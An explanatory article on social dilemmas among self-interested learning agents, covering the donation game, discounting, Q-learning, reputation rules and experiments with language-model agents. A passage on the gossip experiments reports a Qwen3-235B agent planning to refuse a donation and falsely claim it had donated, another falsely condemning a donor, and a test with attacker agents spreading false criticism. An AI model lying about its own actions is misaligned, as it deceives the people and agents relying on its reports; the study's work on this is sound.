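# Social dilemmas among self-interested learning agents

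## What a social dilemma is and what a self-interested learner maximises

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone in a group would do better if all cooperated, but each member has a personal incentive not to. In overfishing, the standard example, each fisher gains from a bigger catch this year, but if everyone takes one, the fish run out. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas in people and animals for decades. Computer scientists study them in learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) surveys the research on learning agents and lists dilemmas in areas ranging from deforestation to Internet congestion and pricing software.

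### The donation game

In the simplest case, two players choose at the same moment whether to donate or do nothing. They choose only once and never meet again. Donating lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. Doing nothing leaves both payoffs unchanged. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other donates | Other does not |
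|---|---|---|
| **Donate** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **Do not donate** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here, donating is cooperating and not donating is defecting. Each donation lowers the donor's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. The collective welfare is the sum of everyone's rewards, so each donation adds 4 to it. It is 8 if both players donate, 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other donates, defecting yields 5 and donating yields 4. If the other defects, defecting yields 0 and donating yields −1. The difference in both cases is 1, the cost of donating. Two players who each consider only their own payoff will therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 4 if both donated.

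Some papers, including *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), use a one-sided version with one donor and one recipient. The donor then chooses between payoffs of −1 and 0, and the gap is again c.

### Greed and fear

Game theorists give the four possible payoffs letters. R is the reward each player gets for mutual cooperation and P is the "punishment" each gets for mutual defection. When only one cooperates, that player gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (temptation). In the donation game R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

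- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last pair are called greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Greed means that defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear means that cooperating with a defector yields a lower payoff than defecting against one. The three classic games differ in which of these inequalities hold. The first three rows below use the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

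| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Donation game (b = 5, c = 1) | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Chicken has greed but no fear. Each player would like to be the only defector, but mutual defection is the worst result for both, so the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. The Stag Hunt has fear but no greed, because nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator and the only problem is doubt about whether the other player will cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the greed and fear gaps always equal c. It is unusually easy to analyse because a cooperator gives up the same amount whatever the partner does.

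Definitions of a social dilemma vary somewhat. An older one, which Fatima and colleagues trace to Dawes, requires defection to be the better choice whatever the other player does, which rules out Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Their survey follows a looser definition from Liebrand, as much of the literature does, and leaves out the condition 2R > T + S. Its example of Chicken fails that condition, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 2, so both outcomes sum to 6. If the game were repeated, two players who took turns exploiting each other would do as well as two steady cooperators. Leibo and colleagues also extend their conditions to games that unfold over time, by comparing the long-run returns of whole learned policies.

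### Paying into a pool, taking from a stock

With more than two players, part of a contribution often comes back to the contributor. The standard model is the linear public goods game, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analyses alongside the donation game. Each of n players decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, where 1 < r < n, and everyone receives an equal share of it, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed returns r/n to the contributor, which is less than 1, and r to the group, which is more than 1.

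Say there are four players and r = 2. If all of them pay 10, the pool grows from 40 to 80, everyone receives 20, and each ends up 10 ahead. If one pays nothing, the pool grows from 30 to 60 and everyone receives 15, which leaves the three payers 5 ahead and the free rider 15 ahead. If r were above n, a player would profit from paying in even if no one else did, so there would be no dilemma. If r were below 1, the pool would pay out less than the players put in.

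With two players, this is the donation game again. If r = 5/3 and only one player contributes 6, the pool becomes 10 and each player receives 5, so the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 5. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. With r fixed at 2, a contributor recovers half of each unit in a group of four, but only a tenth in a group of twenty. Fatima and colleagues also note that a player facing one partner can reward or punish that partner's last choice, but the effect of one player's actions is harder to see among many players.

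*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) separates public goods dilemmas from commons dilemmas. In a public goods dilemma, agents are tempted not to contribute to something that all share. In a commons dilemma, they are tempted to take too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery. This reverses the arithmetic of the public goods case, because the taker keeps all of the extra catch and bears only a fraction of the damage. The damage also tends to arrive later than the catch, which a payoff table for a single round cannot show.

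### Reward, return and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions over time. It observes a *state*, which is the current situation, such as how many fish are left or what a partner did last time. It then takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward.

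Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and the reward for a single step can be misleading. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a rover that has to get back to its base on Mars. It can take a steep slope directly there for a reward of 10, but half the time it falls and gets −10. A longer route begins with a loss of 1 and carries a smaller risk of getting stuck. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to accept that loss. Donating likewise brings a sure loss now and perhaps something better later.

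To compare such choices the agent needs one number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return can be written more briefly as the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on, and most of what follows uses this form.

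Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an agent with γ = 0 myopic, because it counts only the immediate reward. At γ = 0.99, the default for both Zhu and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Albrecht and colleagues give two equivalent readings of γ. It can be the weight on later rewards, or it can reflect a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends after each step, as when a rover's battery has a 5% chance of failing at each step and γ is 0.95. They also insist that γ is part of the objective, not a setting for tuning the algorithm. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore has a different goal from one with γ = 0.99, and its lower γ doesn't make it a worse learner.

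A *Q-value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a particular state and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Real agents have to estimate them, and the classic method, Q-learning, nudges an estimate after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

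The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose a learner with α = 0.1 plays donor in the one-shot game, with both estimates starting at 0. There is no next state, so the next-state term is zero. The first donation gives a reward of −1, which lowers the estimate for donating to −0.1. A second lowers it to −0.19, and with more donations it approaches −1. The estimate for defecting stays at 0.

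After a single donation, then, defecting already looks better, and a learner that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never donate again. That does the learner no harm here, but it could be a lasting mistake if donations brought rewards only later, or only after a partner changed its behaviour. Learning agents therefore *explore*, which means that with some small probability they ignore their estimates and act at random.

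### What "self-interested" means

In this literature, a self-interested agent is one whose objective contains only its own reward, so the sum above runs over that agent's rewards alone. Zhu and colleagues, whose agents are language models, include this definition in the agents' instructions: "your utility function is only your own expected payoff". In a related game, they add that the agent may raise other agents' payoffs when this increases its own return. Such an agent might therefore donate continually. The term describes only what the agent maximises, not its motives, if it has any.

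By contrast, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective that mixes everyone's total payoff, with weight w, and the agent's own payoff, with weight 1 − w. In the donation game, donating changes the agent's own payoff by −1 and the total by 4, so it is worthwhile when 4w exceeds 1 − w, or when w is above one fifth. For any b and c, the threshold is c/b. An agent with w above the threshold donates even to a stranger in a one-shot game. It faces no dilemma because its designer included the other player's gain in its objective.

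The extreme version is a shared team reward, where every agent receives the same number. If that number is the sum of all the agents' rewards, each donation brings the donor 4, and no agent gains by defecting. But team rewards create a problem of credit assignment, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*. An agent that sees a team reward of 4 cannot tell whether its own donation or its partner's produced it. They note that separate rewards are easier to learn from, but that games with separate rewards have many stable outcomes that are poor for the group. A team reward is also not always available, because agents that work for different owners usually have different rewards.

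### When a donation pays for itself

Now put a self-interested agent in a donation game that has a future. If it donates, it pays c now and goes on to collect some return from the next step on. If it defects, it pays nothing and goes on to collect some other return. Write V(donate) and V(defect) for those two later returns. By the short form of the discounted return,

value of donating = −c + γV(donate)

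value of defecting = γV(defect)

Subtract the second from the first and write ΔV for V(donate) − V(defect). Donating is better by −c + γΔV. So a self-interested agent donates only if

**γΔV > c**

The discounted future gain from donating has to exceed the cost. With c = 1, ΔV must be above about 1.01 when γ = 0.99, above 2 when γ = 0.5, and above 10 when γ = 0.1. When γ = 0, no future gain is enough.

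The benefit b does not appear in the test. Raising b from 5 to 500 makes the donation do a hundred times as much good, but it does not change the donor's decision unless some of that good returns to the donor. If the partner donates at the same moment, the agent receives b from the partner whichever action it takes, so b cancels when the agent compares the two actions.

The choice therefore depends on ΔV, which can easily be zero. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a setting in which only the recipient sees what the donor did and the two never meet again. No other agent's later behaviour can depend on the act, so V(donate) and V(defect) are the same number V. The agent compares −c + γV with γV, and defecting is better by c at every value of γ, including 1, because γ only scales the difference in future value, which is zero. For example, if c = 1, an agent that expects 200 in future rewards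 and does not discount them gets 199 if it donates and 200 if it defects.

For ΔV to be positive, the act has to change something that later affects the donor's own reward. The recipient might return the favour, or other agents might hear of it and treat the donor better. The change can also be in the environment, without any response from other agents. For example, a fish left in the water may breed, and the boat that spared it may catch some of the offspring. In group games, the test must account for the part of the contribution that returns to the donor immediately. In the linear public goods game, this leaves an immediate loss of c(1 − r/n) to compare with γΔV.

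The game fixes b and c, but ΔV depends on the policies of the other agents, who may also be learning. A learner acts on its estimate of ΔV, which can be wrong if it has rarely donated to partners who would have repaid it.

### Why separate improvement can leave everyone worse off

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Albrecht and colleagues describe checking for one by finding the best payoff each agent could get while the others' strategies stay fixed, then comparing it with the agent's current payoff. In the one-shot donation game, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either donor could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since either agent would drop from 0 to −1 by donating, and it is the only one. Leaving aside strategies that randomise, Chicken has two equilibria,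 each with one cooperator and one defector, and the Stag Hunt also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

So an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. A stricter notion for games played over time is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. This excludes threats that an agent would not find worthwhile to carry out.

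Repetition can add cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. Albrecht and colleagues summarise the folk theorems, a family of results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria once γ is close enough to 1. Fatima and colleagues consider it a weakness that, when there are many equilibria, classical theory does not settle which one the players will reach or how they would all come to expect the same one. To find out, one has to look at how the agents learn.

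The simplest kind is the *independent learner*, which learns from its own experience and treats the other learners as part of its environment. Suppose two of them play the one-shot donation game repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds, and both start out donating, so each gets 4. One tries defecting as it explores, gets 5, and shifts towards defecting. The other now gets −1 for donating, finds that it gets 0 by defecting, and shifts as well. Each learner's change raised its own reward by 1 and lowered the other's by 5, so both end up 4 worse off than they started, although neither made an error by its own measure.

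Better learning algorithms do not obviously help. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out that the usual refinements, such as less noisy updates or a training signal that draws on all agents' information, still optimise each agent's own return. When agents learn independently, what one agent has learned about the value of an action also goes out of date as the other changes its policy. The paper links this to overly greedy behaviour and mutual defection.

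Self-interested learners can still come to cooperate, depending on how they learn as well as on their incentives. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Pairs of learners that each follow the gradient of their own payoff nevertheless converge to mutual defection, as does a population whose members all learn at the same rate. When the learning rates vary, the population settles on generous versions of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, and earns close to the highest possible total payoff.

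## Donating to strangers: when reputation makes help worth its cost

A self-interested agent donates only if doing so raises its later reward by enough to offset what it gives up. The simplest way to arrange this is for the same two agents to meet again, so that the recipient can return the favour. In the repeated donation game that Zhu and colleagues study, no two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain only if strangers find out what it did and treat it better as a result. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because someone other than the recipient returns the favour.

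### The game

Each round randomly pairs two agents who have not met before, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor either gives up c so that the recipient gains b, or does nothing. The two never meet again, and each switches roles for its next encounter, with a new partner. If everyone donates, an agent that starts as a donor gets −c, b, −c, b and so on. Zhu and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 5, so this agent averages 2 per encounter.

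The game can have a known number of rounds or no end. It can also differ in who learns what the donor did:

- **Private monitoring:** only the donor and the recipient know.
- **Perfect public monitoring:** everyone sees every act.
- **Public gossip:** only the pair sees the act, but the recipient then sends everyone a message about it, which may be false.

The endless version of the game is an idealisation, because it needs an endless supply of newcomers for no two agents to meet twice. Nine agents, for example, form only 36 pairs, so they run out of strangers after 36 encounters.

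### Where cooperation cannot last

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, all the agents know this, and all of them see every act. The donor in round 10 has no later reward to protect, so it saves c by refusing, whatever the recipient's record. The donor in round 9 can predict this refusal. It refuses too, because a good record won't earn it a donation in round 10. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. The future gain from donating, ΔV, is therefore zero in every round.

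Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Zhu and colleagues use it to prove that defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the game has a known end. Raising b or setting γ to 1 does not change this result. But the argument works only if there is a last round from which the agents can count back.

Removing the last round is not enough if monitoring is private, because ΔV is then still zero. Universal defection is again the only equilibrium.

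### The price of one refusal

Now let the game go on forever and let everyone see every act. Suppose all the agents follow a community-wide version of *grim trigger*: they donate as long as nobody has ever refused, and after the first refusal nobody donates again. Take a donor in a community with no refusals so far. If it donates now and keeps to the strategy, its discounted return is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

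If it refuses, it gets 0 now and 0 ever after. To compare the two, group the first stream into pairs, each made up of a donation and the benefit that follows it:

(γb − c) + γ²(γb − c) + γ⁴(γb − c) + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

The denominator is positive for any γ below 1, so the sign depends only on γb − c. The donor does at least as well by donating if

**γ ≥ c/b**

The test from the one-shot game, γΔV > c, gives the same answer. Here ΔV is the stream of payoffs the donor loses by refusing, b − γc + γ²b − …, which sums to (b − γc)/(1 − γ²). Substituting this into the test and simplifying gives γb > c. The donor is indifferent when γb = c.

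With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. The table compares the cost an agent saves by refusing with the later rewards it loses.

| γ | Saved now by refusing | Later rewards lost, γΔV | Net gain from donating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 199.5 | 198.5 |

Unlike in the one-shot game, the benefit b now affects the donor's decision, because the donor will receive b from the next stranger. If b rose to 50, the threshold would fall to 0.02. With the original b, if an agent received help two steps after each donation rather than one, each pair would be worth γ²b − c, and the threshold would rise to the square root of c/b, or about 0.45.

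Above the threshold, universal defection is still an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.99 and all the other agents refuse everyone, whatever their record. A donation then costs 1 and brings nothing back, so the best reply is to refuse as well. Self-interested agents can sustain cooperation when γ ≥ c/b, but this condition doesn't guarantee that they will, or that agents learning by trial and error would come to cooperate.

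### When the recipient does the reporting

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can replace public monitoring at the same threshold if recipients report truthfully. However, recipients have no strong reason to do so. In the proof, a recipient's message affects only the donor's record, so the recipient does equally well whether it lies or tells the truth.

Under the strategy in that proof, donors give to anyone whom nobody has reported for defecting and refuse everyone else. This gives a donor with a clean record a reason to help a known defector. If the donor refuses, as the strategy requires, the defector will truthfully report the refusal, and strangers will then refuse this donor too. At γ = 0.99, refusing would save the donor 1 but lose it later rewards worth about 199. The donor does better to give, and if every donor reasons this way, defectors keep receiving donations and the threat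 of refusal no longer deters defection.

The community-wide grim trigger avoids this problem because after one refusal, nobody has a good record left to protect. But if agents learn about refusals through gossip, the victim of a refusal has a reason to hide it, since an honest report would end all donations, including those the victim expects to receive. In a large population, the agents can solve both problems by counting a refusal against a donor only if the donor refused to help someone in good standing.

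### Image scoring and the trouble with punishing

Biologists had faced the same problem earlier. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each player a public score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player's strategy is a number k, and it helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Players inherit their strategies and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, but they don't learn or plan.

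In one simulation with 100 players, b = 1 and c = 0.1, each player had an average of 2.5 encounters per generation. After 166 generations every player had k = 0, so they all helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as refused. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, the population cycled. Discriminating players displaced defectors. Players who helped everyone then spread by chance, since they do as well as discriminators when there are no defectors. Once they were common, defectors could exploit them, until discriminators took over again.

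Cooperation also depended on what share of the population saw each encounter. When about ten onlookers saw each one, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100. In a simplified version of the model, Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation requires q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that helping is worthwhile for a reinforcement learner when γq > c/b. Here c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit of being helped, γ is the weight the learner gives to the next encounter, and q is the probability that the next partner knows its record. An agent that refuses to help saves c now but loses b in the next encounter if that partner knows about the refusal, so its expected discounted loss is γqb. With b = 5 and c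 = 1, an agent with γ = 0.5 needs its record to reach more than 40% of its future partners.

Image scoring depends only on what the donor did, so a player who refuses to help a persistent defector loses a point, just like a player who refuses a generous stranger, and may then lose help from others. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that a discriminator "pays for this by having his own score reduced". The *standing* rule fixes this. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing someone in good standing. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* traces the rule to the economist Robert Sugden. The table shows how a donor is judged under three rules, using the definitions in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025).

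| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | **bad** |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Simple standing and stern judging are two of the eight rules that theorists call the "leading eight". All eight let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. Geng and colleagues find that, when everyone can see reputations, each of the eight can sustain cooperation among learners if γ > c/b.

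### Nine agents and a public log

These models fix the rule of judgement in advance. In ALIGN, a set-up by Zhu and colleagues, language-model agents instead judge one another in words. Each recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Later donors can read the full log of messages before they decide. The agents also write reflections after each encounter and keep them in memory.

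The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gives it the value of γ. Nine agents played 36 encounters, so every pair met once and each agent made four decisions as a donor. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, four of which they classed as chat models and four as reasoning models, and ran each set-up with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the donor donated. Only the fourth column covers games with a stated end, and γ was 0.99 in all but the last two columns.

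| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 90 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 62 | 50 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 1 | 24 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 1 |
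| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 65 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 4 |

Without gossip, all four reasoning models never donated, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time, although it had nothing to gain. With gossip, every model donated more than half the time.

The averages hide large differences between runs. Qwen3-235B's 69% has a standard error of 24 points, which is only possible if some runs ended near full cooperation and at least one ended near none. Such a split is expected in a game with both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium.

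The "gossip" and "known end" columns make an especially clean comparison because both games stopped after 36 encounters and differed only in what the prompt told the agents about the game's length. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always donated when the prompt described an endless game and never did when it gave the number of rounds. GPT-4o mini hardly reacted, and still donated 96% of the time in the game with a known end, where donating is never in the donor's interest.

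Varying γ gave similar results. The threshold for γ is 0.2, so donating should be a mistake at 0.1 and can be worthwhile at 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini almost never donated at 0.1, but donated 80% and 97% of the time, respectively, at 0.5. In one explanation at 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner put the value of cooperating at about 2, which agrees with the formula. GPT-4o mini donated every time at both values.

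Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, rather than less cooperative by nature as earlier work had suggested. In the donation game, the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini support this well, and those for Qwen3-235B support it roughly. Kimi-K2's results do not, because it donated 52% of the time at γ = 0.1.

Results from another of their games, a simulated market, were also mixed. Sellers could cut their costs by supplying low-quality goods, which was always more profitable when there were no public reviews. Yet sellers that ran on o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews. Sellers that ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner fitted the theory better, supplying high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them.

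### Free riders, false praise and bare signals

To test the system's robustness, Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to donate and never sent messages. The more often the others met it, the less they donated to it. In another test, two attackers refused everyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned higher payoffs than the attackers. According to Zhu and colleagues, the more capable agents checked the gossip against their own experience and discounted the false reports.

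Ordinary agents sometimes lied too, or got the facts wrong. In one case, a Qwen3-235B recipient received a donation and then publicly condemned the donor for refusing. When Zhu and colleagues let donors post their own account alongside the recipient's, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always donated and told the truth, while Qwen3-235B never donated and told the truth 36% of the time. One Qwen3-235B agent reasoned that a refusal in the first round would go unpunished because nobody had a record yet, and that claiming to have donated might help. Because every Qwen3-235B donor refused, its agents earned nothing.

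Zhu and colleagues also ran the endless game with γ = 0.99 while removing parts of the set-up one at a time. In one set of runs, they removed the prompts' hints about equilibrium reasoning. One such hint was to check whether a one-step departure from a plan would raise the total payoff, the same check that produced the γ ≥ c/b threshold above. In another set, they removed the written reflections. In two more, they replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, telling the agents in one set that 1 meant approval and leaving the meaning open in the other.

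| Model | Full gossip | No equilibrium hints | No reflections | 0 or 1, meaning given | 0 or 1, meaning open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 91 | 98 | 47 | 26 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 58 | 100 | 81 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 20 |
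| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 46 | 0 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini donated every time even without the hints, so the hints were not the main cause of cooperation. The remaining instructions did still include a question about whether deviating would raise the agent's total payoff. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped donating altogether when they had no reflections.

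In the last column, where the signals' meaning was left open, o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%, although the payoffs were the same and a cooperative equilibrium still existed. The agents could have settled on 1 for a donation and 0 for a refusal. But a donor has no reason to donate to earn a 1 unless it expects strangers to reward that signal, and o4-mini gave this reason in one explanation of its refusal. Ordinary language avoids the problem because praise already counts as good and criticism as bad for every agent.

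### What the agents knew already

The experiment is therefore good evidence that some language models can recognise when reputation makes a donation worth its cost, and act on it, but much weaker evidence that self-interested learning produces cooperation. The agents' weights never changed, and the prompt specified what to maximise, the value of γ, and that future agents might base their behaviour on past messages. Each agent made only four decisions, so it had little chance to learn from its payoffs and mostly had to predict the effects of a bad record. In the "endless" game, most of those effects would have come after the experiment stopped.

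Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may come from ideas about reputation and punishment that the models picked up in training. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with their study, shows how hard the problem is without such ideas. Lin and colleagues placed a single learning agent in a population that already judged and rewarded donors by fixed rules. Whenever the best policy was to tell good recipients from bad, all four existing learning algorithms they tested treated every recipient alike. A donation's later consequences for the donor depend on one agent's judgement and then another's decision, and these algorithms could not trace that chain. A method that explicitly calculates it reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark.

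Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that experiments which give language models their stakes through the prompt cannot reveal what stakes the models bring with them. This concern applies to the reasoning models here, since watching an agent follow an instruction to be selfish reveals little about what it would do without one. It applies less to GPT-4o mini, which kept donating at γ = 0.1 even though the same instruction gave it reason to stop. Something other than the stated objective was affecting its choices, perhaps a habit from training or a mistake in reasoning.

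### Strategies handed down between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied a similar game two years earlier, with selection between strategies in place of gossip. Twelve agents each began with 10 units. In each round, each donor gave as much as it liked, and the recipient got double that amount. No pair met twice. Donors could see what share of its resources the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what that recipient had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

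After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies, and the game started again. The experiment ran for ten generations in all. The models' weights stayed fixed here too, but the written strategies changed, and those that earned more were more likely to survive. In this respect the experiment is closer to Nowak and Sigmund's simulations than to ALIGN.

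Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose over the generations in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o they declined slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash several runs improved and then collapsed. Initial generosity seems to have mattered for Claude. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may be bound to end in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below a certain level, but five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

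Changes in Claude's strategies suggest that reputation played a part. One first-generation strategy opened with a donation of 40%. By the tenth generation, another opened with 62%, weighted the records of three earlier donors, and gave less to anyone whose last donation was under 24%. Claude improved less when Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step back. One possible explanation is that donors need to know whom a recipient refused before they can tell a punisher from a free rider, but Vallinder and Hughes note that the longer record may simply give donors more information about the population.

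Selection may not explain all of the increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from how each one rewrites a strategy, regardless of which strategies earn more. Vallinder and Hughes proposed testing this by placing new agents in a fixed population, but they did not run the test.

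Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds this game would have, so that the agents could not reason backwards from the last one. Zhu and colleagues object that the game has a finite horizon, so cooperation is not an equilibrium in it. This is only partly right, because to an agent that doesn't know when the game will end, the chance of another round works like a discount factor. Donations double, so c/b is 0.5. On a rough calculation that treats each donation as a fixed cost, an agent could find giving worthwhile if it thought the chance of another round was at least 0.5.

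But selection acts on the results of the 12 rounds actually played, whatever the agents know. The prompt showed donors the current round number, so a strategy could include a rule to give nothing in round 12. An agent with that rule would finish richer than an otherwise identical one and would be more likely to survive. If the rule spread, giving nothing in round 11 would become an advantage too, and selection could slowly eliminate cooperation, starting from the last round, without any agent reasoning backwards. Ten generations may have been too few for this. The tenth-generation Claude strategy that opened with 62% instead called for raising donations by 7 percentage points in the final 14% of rounds, though the agent could not know when those rounds had begun.

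## Two Q-learners in a repeated donation game

The language models in the donation experiments already had ideas about reputation and punishment before the first round. A Q-learner starts with only a table of numbers, so it is a cleaner test of whether trial and error can lead self-interested agents to cooperate where cooperation is an equilibrium. In the simplest setting, two learners meet every round and simultaneously choose whether to donate. With b = 3 and c = 1, each learner gets 2 if both donate and 0 if neither does. If only one donates, the donor gets −1 and the other gets 3.

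Researchers have studied games like this for thirty years. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried Q-learning when most reinforcement learning research avoided games that mix shared and conflicting interests. Some later studies found cooperation and others did not. Geng and colleagues have now derived exact conditions for cooperation in several versions of the game, which explain much of the disagreement.

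### Learning without memory

After each action, a Q-learner moves its estimate for that action a fraction α of the way towards a *target*, which is the reward plus γ times its highest estimate in the next state. A learner that remembers nothing about earlier rounds is always in the same state, so it has just two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Suppose learners A and B start with all their estimates at 0, and α and γ are both 0.5. In round 1, both happen to cooperate. In round 2, A explores by defecting.

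| Round | Moves (A, B) | A's update | B's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | target 2; Q(C) goes from 0 to 1 | target 2; Q(C) goes from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | D, C | target 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5; Q(D) goes from 0 to 1.75 | target −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5; Q(C) goes from 1 to 0.25 |
| 3 | D, C | target 3 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 3.88; Q(D) goes from 1.75 to 2.81 | target −1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.88; Q(C) goes from 0.25 to −0.31 |

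B's estimate for defecting is still 0, which is now higher than its estimate of −0.31 for cooperating, so B defects from round 4. With both defecting, A's estimate for defecting shrinks by a quarter each round. It twice drops below A's estimate for cooperating, so A cooperates again in rounds 8 and 14. B defects both times, so A gets −1 each time. From round 15 on, both defect unless one of them explores.

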